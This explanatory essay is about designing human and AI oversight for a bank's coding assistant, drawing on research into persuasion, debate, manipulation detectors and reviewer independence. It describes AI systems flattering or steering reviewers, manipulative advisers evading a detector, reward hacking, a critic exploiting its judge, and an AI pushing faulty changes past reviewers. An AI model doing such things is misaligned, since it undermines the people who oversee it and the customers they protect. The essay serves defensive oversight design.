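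The best evidence for forms comes from Hossain and colleagues, whose reviewers did much better with a screen that set out an action's consequences than with a short description. The researchers' software supplied those facts, but if the assistant fills in the form itself, the engineer still has to check the answers. A form also has no field for a fault that nobody foresaw, and adding a box for "anything else" lets the assistant write free-form messages again.

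Blind review, which academic journals and conferences have long used, goes further by hiding who did the work. In 2017 Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin reported an experiment at a computer science conference where two reviewers of each paper could see the authors' names and two could not. Those who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from leading universities and companies. Removing the names usually conceals who wrote a paper. When Le Goues and colleagues asked reviewers at three software conferences to guess who had written the papers, 74 to 90 percent of reviews contained no correct guess.

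At the bank, blind review would mean that the engineer didn't know whether a change came from her assistant, another assistant or a colleague, so she couldn't feel grateful to its author. But she might easily recognise an assistant that names variables the way she does, and blind review would conceal little if the bank had only one assistant.

Hiding who wrote an answer also doesn't hide its style. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people compared answers from pairs of language models without knowing which model had written which. The longer answer won 72 percent of the votes that picked a winner. Some of the longer answers were presumably better, but people may also have taken length as a sign of quality.

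Learning that advice comes from an AI also doesn't necessarily change what a professional does with it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but relied on it just as much and were just as accurate.

Blind review hides the assistant's track record from the engineer, who needs it to decide how much evidence of a fault to demand. The bank could give her the record as a number, such as the share of the assistant's comparable login changes that later turned out to be faulty. She would then have what she could legitimately learn from six weeks of working with the assistant, without developing goodwill toward it.

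The bank could also have one engineer question the assistant and another make the decision. The first would write down what she learned, with references to the code. The second would decide from the code, the test results and those notes, without ever talking to the assistant. No experiment seems to have tried this with an AI, but the research on lying gives some support, since people who only watched the experts' interviews judged almost as well as the experts. This would take two people's time, though, and if the assistant wins over the first engineer, she may write notes that persuade the second.

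### Subtracting style from votes

When many people vote on a system's answers, statisticians can estimate how much style affected the votes and subtract that effect. The best-known example is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models. A visitor asks a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explained in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* how the site had begun to correct its ranking for length and formatting.

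Each model has a quality score *q*, and the difference in style between two answers is *z*. The correction assumes that

log-odds that A beats B = *q*(A) − *q*(B) + *w* × *z*,

where *w* is the weight that voters give to style. With several features, such as length, headings, lists and bold text, each has its own weight and the products are added up. A computer finds the scores and weights that best fit all the votes. It can tell quality from style because the same model sometimes writes the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one. If models tend to win more often when theirs is longer, the calculation credits the extra wins to length.

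For length, *z* is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, then divided by the typical spread of that ratio across all votes. Suppose answer A has 600 tokens (word fragments), answer B has 200, and they are formatted alike. The ratio is 400/800, or 0.5. If the typical spread is 0.4, *z* is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. Suppose also that A's model wins 60 percent of votes in this situation, which is log-odds of ln(60/40), or 0.405. The weight for length that Arena published in 2024 was 0.249, so length accounts for 0.249 × 1.25, or 0.311, of the log-odds. That leaves 0.094 for quality, so A's model would win about 52 percent of votes if the answers were equally long.

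The result depends heavily on the weight. Huang and colleagues estimated it separately in two rounds of voting, and their figures give different answers to the same example:

| Source of the weight | Weight for length | A's share of votes at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, first round | 0.169 | 54.8% |
| Arena, 2024 | 0.249 | 52.4% |
| Huang and colleagues, second round | 0.394 | 47.8% |

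With the last weight, B's model becomes the better one. The first-round estimate was so uncertain that the true weight could have been zero.

The correction can only remove the effect of features that someone has measured. The 2024 version did not account for tone, so a model could still gain votes by being cheerful. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added tone and emojis in 2025, after finding that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Models known for their emotional style then fell in the ranking. The correction still doesn't cover agreement with a user's mistake, which would be hard to add because someone would first have to establish that the user was mistaken.

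The correction may also remove real quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes on a similar site run by the French government. Correcting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The corrected ranking matched six of seven tests of ability less well than the original did, though it should have matched them better if the correction had removed mostly bias. Each comparison included too few models to be sure of the difference. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

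Correcting a score for style doesn't stop a system from adapting to voters either. In the study by Huang and colleagues, ten AI agents each trained a version of the same language model, received the public's votes on it, and had three more days to improve it. The typical answer from one agent's model grew from 61 tokens to 508. Even after correction for style, the model's expected share of votes in comparisons with a reference model rose from about 23 to 45 percent. The fuller answers may well have been more useful, or the correction may have missed part of what voters liked about them, and we can't tell which from the votes.

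This method works best for raters, because developers pool the raters' votes. It can't help the engineer with a single change. The bank could use it on the records of all 500 reviewers to estimate how much more often they approve changes that come with a compliment. The bank would also need to count faults that appear later.

### Judging before seeing the system's case

The engineer could also read the code and write down a provisional verdict before opening the assistant's explanation. Or she could list what would make her reject a login change before she sees one. Psychologists call these techniques cognitive forcing, and they began in fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name a second possible illness before settling on the first.

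In the best-known experiment with AI, from 2021, Zana Buçinca and her colleagues made people either commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for the recommendation, or ask for it. People then followed wrong recommendations less often than when they saw the recommendation and an explanation straight away. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

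Newer results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias caused by an AI's recommendations. In its own experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with an AI that steered them towards certain choices, while a second AI watched for manipulation. Without help, people went along with 71.7 percent of the steered recommendations. A plain warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7 percent. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0 percent, which didn't differ reliably from either of the other two. Making people think more brought no clear benefit, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

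Those prompts interrupted a conversation that was already under way, so they didn't test having people make a judgement first. Two other experiments show that a first judgement is easy to overturn. In the flood-barrier experiment, the assistant overturned most of the approvals people had already given. In the other, Rahman and colleagues had 240 people rank three drug companies' shares, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and rank them again. Thirty-five percent changed their ranking when the AI gave everyone the same arguments, and 59 percent did when it framed the arguments around each person's background and values. Matching its manner to the person's personality made no reliable difference.

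Neither experiment had a group that skipped the first judgement, so they can't show how much it protected people. The questions also had no right answer, whereas the engineer can test code. But the experiments suggest that writing "reject" on a form won't protect her if a long conversation with the assistant follows.

A provisional verdict may be more valuable to the bank as a record. Suppose the engineer provisionally rejects 30 of 100 changes, then approves 12 of them after reading the assistant's explanations. The bank could test all 30 thoroughly. If the explanations helped her judge, the 12 should contain a smaller share of faulty changes than the 18 she still rejected. If the shares are about the same, the explanations changed her mind without improving her judgement. Thirty changes would give only a rough answer, but the bank could pool results from many reviewers.

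This procedure takes time and may make reviewers stubborn. A forced delay of two minutes would add an hour and twenty minutes to the day of somebody who approves forty requests. Rahman and colleagues note that people tend to discount advice that is far from their first judgement, so a reviewer who has committed herself too early may dismiss a sound explanation. It makes sense to reserve the procedure for changes that could do serious harm.

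### Three months of reading an AI's conversations

All these measures change an overseer's working day, and short experiments can't show how. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (October 2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

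The tutors found the work repetitive and soon doubted that it mattered. One said it was "like a chore". After two months, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter the conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message students and receive comments on their feedback. The researchers also rewrote the assistant's instructions once, based on what the tutors had said.

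The filter helped most with boredom, because tutors could choose the conversations worth reading. Sharing gave them a sense of community. But they still couldn't tell whether their feedback made a difference, and they didn't agree on what the assistant should be doing. One tutor noticed that they had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one chat and the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can settle this, because somebody in charge has to decide what counts as good behaviour.

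The study covered only eight tutors and about three weeks of the new design, too little to estimate the size of any of these effects. It also didn't measure how many errors the tutors caught or whether the assistant's manner swayed them. But it does raise a problem for the bank, because identical forms and compulsory delays would make reviewing more repetitive, and a bored engineer may check less. Asking reviewers to write down their criteria first will also produce 500 different standards unless the bank sets one. If it does, it should also tell reviewers what happened to the faults they reported.

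### When a narrower channel makes oversight worse

Some faults are very hard to find without an explanation. If the assistant has changed how the bank stores passwords because another system is about to close, the engineer can't judge the change from the code alone. Conversation can also help. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which dialogue with an AI did more than a fixed explanation to help people judge when to rely on it. They also cite studies in which dialogue led people to rely on an AI that was wrong.

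*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and Liao, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations made them rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources and visible contradictions seem to have helped by giving people something to check, whereas an explanation alone seems mainly to have encouraged them to rely on the answer.

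The disagreement depends largely on how hard an explanation is to verify. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking them took less effort than doing the task unaided. The engineer can check "Line 212 rejects expired passwords, and this test shows it" in seconds by running the test, but to check "This design is more robust" she would have to analyse the whole design herself.

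People who want to limit what the system can tell the engineer are right about praise, reassurance and any claim she has no time to check. They are also right when the system may have a reason to mislead her, because its explanations will then draw her attention to the sound parts of the change. Their critics are right when the problem is what the change is meant to do, or when the system's answer points her to evidence that would have taken her hours to find.

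The bank can get much of both by controlling the order of the review and letting the engineer lead it. She would read the form and the code, write her provisional verdict, and then put specific questions to the assistant, which would have to answer each with something she can run or look up. She would check those answers and close the conversation before making her final decision. Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. It would also take too long for most of the small permissions agents ask for, which may be better left to automatic limits on what an agent can do.

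## Do extra reviewers, rotation or a second AI help?

However well the bank designs the engineer's review, a system can keep trying to get a faulty change past her. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Requiring a second reviewer's approval lowers that to about 2 percent, if the second reviewer is just as hard to sway and decides independently.

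But second reviewers often don't decide independently. They read the same message from the assistant, rely on the same tests and may know that a colleague has already approved the change. If the second reviewer approves a fifth of the bad changes that the first let through, the chance is 33 percent.

| Who must approve | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 200 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1% | 87% |
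| Two who decide independently | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two, if the second follows the first 20% of the time | 0.2% | 33% |
| Two, if the second follows the first 50% of the time | 0.5% | 63% |
| Three, if each follows the earlier ones 50% of the time | 0.25% | 39% |

Two reviewers who defer to each other a fifth of the time protect the bank better than three who do so half the time, so independence matters more than the number of reviewers.

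These figures also assume that the system can fail 199 times without consequences. Suppose instead that reviewers report one in 20 failed attempts, and the bank withdraws the system after the first report. The chance that the system gets past a single reviewer at least once then falls from 87 to 17 percent. With two reviewers, the second of whom follows the first 20 percent of the time, the chance that it gets past both falls from 33 to 4 percent.

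### What a second reviewer adds in practice

People often do less when they think somebody else will act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85 percent went for help before it ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening.

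Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines, which is closer to the bank's review. Johanna Westbrook and her colleagues watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital give thousands of doses, and reported in 2021 that only about 1 percent of the required double checks were independent. Usually the second nurse already knew the first one's answer or skipped part of the check. The researchers found no link between the required double checks and fewer errors.

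Adding a second person doesn't necessarily reduce automation bias. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues found that two-person crews in a simulated flight followed a computer's wrong advice about as often as people working alone.

In the signal detection model, the bank's engineer approves 15.9 percent of faulty changes at her original threshold. Two such reviewers, each deciding independently and able to block a change, would approve only 2.5 percent, but they would also send back 29 percent of sound changes, compared with 15.9 percent for one reviewer. If both skim because they count on each other, and each approves half of the faulty changes, together they would approve 25 percent, and the bank would be better off with one careful reviewer.

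Reviewers can stay more independent by writing down their verdicts before they talk. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about little-known technologies after reading arguments for both sides. Discussing the claims in small groups afterwards did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before and 62.2 percent after. Adding up their separate votes, with more weight given to confident judges, was the most accurate method, at 65.3 percent.

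Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. If seven people are each right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 71 percent of the time. If a misleading argument lowers each person's accuracy to 40 percent, the majority is right only 29 percent of the time. Voudouris (2026), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, warns in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that AI systems can aim their arguments at shared blind spots.

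### The two-person check in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require a second check on matches from remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick out faces in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. European or national law can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that the rule would be disproportionate there.

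The law requires little independence between the two people, despite the word "separately". According to a recital (an explanatory passage accompanying the Act) quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they may come from the same organisation and one may be the system's operator. Two colleagues on the same shift could satisfy the rule even if one always defers to the other.

The rule isn't in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, along with the rest of Article 14 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification. Article 14 applies to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such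 changes.

The two-person rule wouldn't cover the bank's coding assistant, which identifies nobody. The bank would have to adopt such a rule voluntarily.

### Changing reviewers before they grow too familiar

Auditors check a company's accounts for investors while working closely with the company's staff, sometimes for years. In their profession's ethics code, a "familiarity threat" is the risk that a long or close relationship makes an auditor too sympathetic to a client or too accepting of its work. The engineer faces much the same risk after six weeks with a helpful assistant.

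Regulators have responded by requiring auditors to rotate. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American law has required the partner in charge of a public company's audit to step down after five years. The European Union requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change the whole audit firm, generally after ten years, though member countries can allow longer.

Studies give little sign that forcing companies to change audit firms improves audits. Italy has required such changes since the 1970s. Mara Cameran and her colleagues found in 2015 that the quality of reported earnings there was lower in the first three years after a change than later in the new auditor's term, which suggests that new auditors need time to learn about the company. In South Korea, Soo Young Kwon and colleagues reported in 2014 that compulsory rotation raised audit fees without measurably improving quality.

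A second Italian study, which Cameran published with other colleagues in 2016, found that audit quality was highest in the last three years before a company had to change auditors. By then the auditors knew the company well, but they also had less reason to please it because they couldn't be reappointed. The study can't fully separate these two explanations.

Changing only the partner looks more promising. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found in 2014 that Chinese auditors made more corrections to accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner may have been more careful because a successor would soon look at the same accounts. The firm also keeps its files and most of its staff, so it loses less knowledge. These studies measure the quality of an audit indirectly, from the accounts it produces. Unlike the engineer with her assistant,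 auditors also have a commercial interest in keeping their clients.

At the bank, a new maintainer could work alongside the old one before taking over, so that she would already know something about the assistant. The bank would also have to delete the assistant's notes on individual reviewers, because the assistant might have learned from them what works on people like her.

Rotation also lets the assistant reach more people. If 10 of the bank's 500 reviewers are susceptible, a single permanent reviewer has a 2 percent chance of being susceptible. If the bank draws a new reviewer at random for each of 50 changes, the chance that at least one is susceptible is 64 percent. If two randomly drawn reviewers must approve each change, the chance that both are susceptible for at least one of the 50 changes is under 2 percent. Frequent rotation is therefore much safer when each change also needs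 a second reviewer's approval.

### What counts as a gift from an AI

In the Munich experiment, telling the client about a gift did little to reduce its influence. Some rules ban gifts instead of relying on disclosure. American federal officials, for example, can't accept gifts from people with business before their agency, with exceptions such as items worth up to $20.

Evidence from medicine suggests that bans work better than disclosure. Marissa King and Peter Bearman found in 2017 that American states that banned or restricted drug companies' gifts to doctors reduced prescriptions of newly marketed psychiatric drugs more than states that only required disclosure. Also in 2017, Ian Larkin and colleagues studied 19 academic medical centres that had restricted drug companies' sales visits. The market share of the promoted drugs fell by 1.7 percentage points, from an average of 19.3 percent.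 Many of these centres had limited both gifts and sales representatives' access to doctors, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from limiting gifts.

An AI assistant has no money or possessions to give, but it can do unrequested work. Offering to draft the engineer's self-assessment for her annual review is clearly a favour to her personally. Finding the fault on a Friday evening is harder to classify, because the repair protected the bank's customers as well as her weekend. If all unrequested help were banned, such faults would take longer to find.

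The bank could instead ban help that benefits the reviewer personally and isn't part of the assistant's assigned work. The assistant would report any other fault to a shared list rather than to the person who approves its changes. The bank could also use one assistant to help the engineer and another to submit code for her approval. Unlike the giver in Munich, the assistant that helps her would then not gain from her decision. This may not work if both assistants write in the same style, because her gratitude to one could carry over to the other. Thanks and compliments would need a separate rule, since they give her nothing to refuse or return.

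### A second AI that looks for manipulation

A second AI could enforce the rules about favours and messages by reading everything the assistant writes before the engineer does. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) tested this idea in a small research hackathon project, *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*. Language models played people facing eight kinds of decision, such as whether to report misconduct at work. Other models advised them, some with instructions to steer them towards a bad choice. A detector then read each conversation and judged whether the adviser was manipulative.

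The detector almost never flagged an honest adviser, but it missed 73 percent of the manipulative ones. When the researchers had it score each conversation from 0 to 10 instead, and treated even a low score as a warning, it missed 20 percent. It did best on financial decisions, perhaps because false claims and pressure are more obvious there.

The advisers that planned their approach are the most worrying for oversight. They got lower manipulation scores than those that didn't plan, yet the simulated users followed their advice more often. A detector may therefore be weakest against the systems that manipulate best. The exact rates matter less than this pattern, because simulated users may not respond as people do and the models are now old.

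A more sensitive detector could also overwhelm the bank with false alarms. Suppose one message in a thousand is manipulative, and the detector catches 80 percent of those but flags 1 percent of honest messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it would flag 80 manipulative ones and about 1,000 honest ones. An engineer would soon ignore that many warnings, so the detector would work better if it held back or rewrote suspicious messages automatically and sent only repeated cases to a person.

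The detector's developers could improve it by having another AI invent new ways to mislead reviewers, then training the detector on them. This would also produce a list of tricks that work on people, which the bank would have to guard.

### A second AI that argues the other side

A second AI can also act as an opponent and challenge what the assistant says, whereas a detector examines how it argues. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute, so the debate would help the judge settle questions too difficult to answer alone.

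Experiments in 2024 gave this idea partial support. Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI debaters argue about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. But when Zachary Kenton's team at Google DeepMind used AI judges that had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. The engineer's situation falls between these cases, because she can read the code but doesn't have time to study all of it.

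Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared two debaters with a single adviser. They recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and asked them to judge claims about the disease. The adviser argued for either the true or the false side, chosen at random.

| Help from AI | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
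| Two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

When people started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, half of them ended up wrong. The engineer is in a similar position when she spots a real fault and the assistant explains it away, so she would probably benefit from hearing the opposing argument.

Carro and colleagues found a similar difference in 2026, with a newer model as the debater. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, but fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after a conversation with a single adviser. The fall was small enough to be due to chance. The debate group started below the 50 percent that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6 percent is still a poor score for a gatekeeper. Unlike an engineer reviewing code, the judges couldn't test the claims they were given.

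Style can also sway people who judge debates. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge a written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had made one side wordier, added jargon or faulty logic to it, or reordered its points to exploit first impressions. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the altered side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Only 30 percent of the judges could identify which side had been altered.

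Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an average debate might sway people less. People were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. That comparison is weak because the truthful side spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the others, and one pair may have been harder to judge.

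Debate judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave other reasons. The judges who cited evidence may have been better at the task, but it still makes sense to require an AI critic to support its objections with evidence the engineer can check.

Debate can also help during training, before any reviewer sees the system's work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model approved its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6 percent. When a critic argued against each answer, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for much longer.

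But in early tests the critic learned to exploit the judge. It wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. The limit kept the contest fair but also cut explanations that might have helped. The judge was an AI, so the experiment doesn't show that length would impress a human reviewer as easily, but the research on persuasion gives good reason to expect that it would.

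### When both systems have the same blind spot

A second AI adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how often AI judges err together. For copies of one small model, the correlation between their errors was 0.94 to 0.97 on one test, where 1 means they always failed on the same cases. For a stronger family of models, it was about 0.7. With a correlation of 0.7, averaging seven judges is about as good as averaging 1.3 independent ones. Mixing models from different families didn't make their errors independent.

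*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 answers on which a specialised grading model had been confidently wrong. A panel of three language models from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them. These cases were probably unusually difficult, and some of the official answers may be mistaken, but the result suggests that a panel can help least when one system is confidently wrong.

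Letting AI judges talk to one another can make this worse. When Carro and colleagues set up panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the figures were 54 and 5 percent. Minority judges who were right changed their answer somewhat more often than those who were wrong, though that difference could be due to chance.

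Whether a critic helps also depends on how good it is. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. The paper also describes a 2025 study that compared several oversight methods. Debate did best, but every method worked less often as the system under review grew more capable. The bank would therefore have to retest its critic whenever it upgrades its assistant.

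A second AI can still help despite these results. A critic that shares most of the assistant's faults can catch the rest, and it can write a test in seconds that would take the engineer an hour. If the critic finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the code is sound. A failing test is more useful, because the engineer can run it without trusting either system.

### A design for approving code changes

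The bank could combine these measures for changes to its login code and give routine changes a lighter review. The assistant would submit its 1,200 lines with a form instead of a message, from a single account labelled as an AI. The bank's software would then run tests that the assistant has never seen.

Next, an AI critic from another developer would read the code and the form. It could raise objections in up to 150 words, and each would have to name a line and include a failing test. The engineer and a colleague drawn at random from another team would each write down a verdict before seeing the critic's objections or the other's verdict. They would then run the critic's tests and decide, and either could block the change.

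| Measure | Weakness it covers | Weakness it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One labelled account that can't choose reviewers or approve anything | Invented colleagues, and the gradual loss of checks seen in the XZ and prison cases | People can still approve bad code themselves |
| Tests the assistant hasn't seen | Code written to pass the usual tests | Faults nobody thought to test for |
| A form, with no personal favours | Praise, gratitude and long lists of claims | False or incomplete answers on the form |
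| A second reviewer with a separate verdict | One reviewer's goodwill or tiredness | Code that misleads both, and more needless rejections |
| An AI critic that must supply failing tests | Too little time to check everything | Faults that both AI systems miss |
| A new maintainer each year, after a month's overlap | Familiarity, and the assistant's knowledge of one person | Some lost knowledge of the code |
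| Release to 1 percent of customers first | Faults that soon cause visible trouble | A hidden fault that does nothing until later |

The most expensive part is the second reviewer. If 5 of the assistant's 40 changes over six weeks affect the login code, and each takes two hours to read, the bank pays for ten extra hours of review. That seems reasonable for code that protects every customer's account, but would be hard to justify for changing a button's colour.

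The bank could plant faults to find out whether the second reviewer is worth the money. Suppose it slips 50 harmless test changes with known faults into the queue over a year, some with plain forms and some with friendly messages that break the rules. Each reviewer misses 10. If their mistakes were independent, about 2 changes would get past both of them. If 6 do, the second reviewer is letting through 60 percent of what the first one misses, and the bank should look into why their mistakes overlap. They may rely on the same tests, or one may be telling the other what to expect.

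Reviewers may learn to recognise planted faults, and a capable system could hide a real fault better than the bank's staff can hide a planted one. The results would therefore probably overstate how reliable the reviewers are against a system trying to mislead them.
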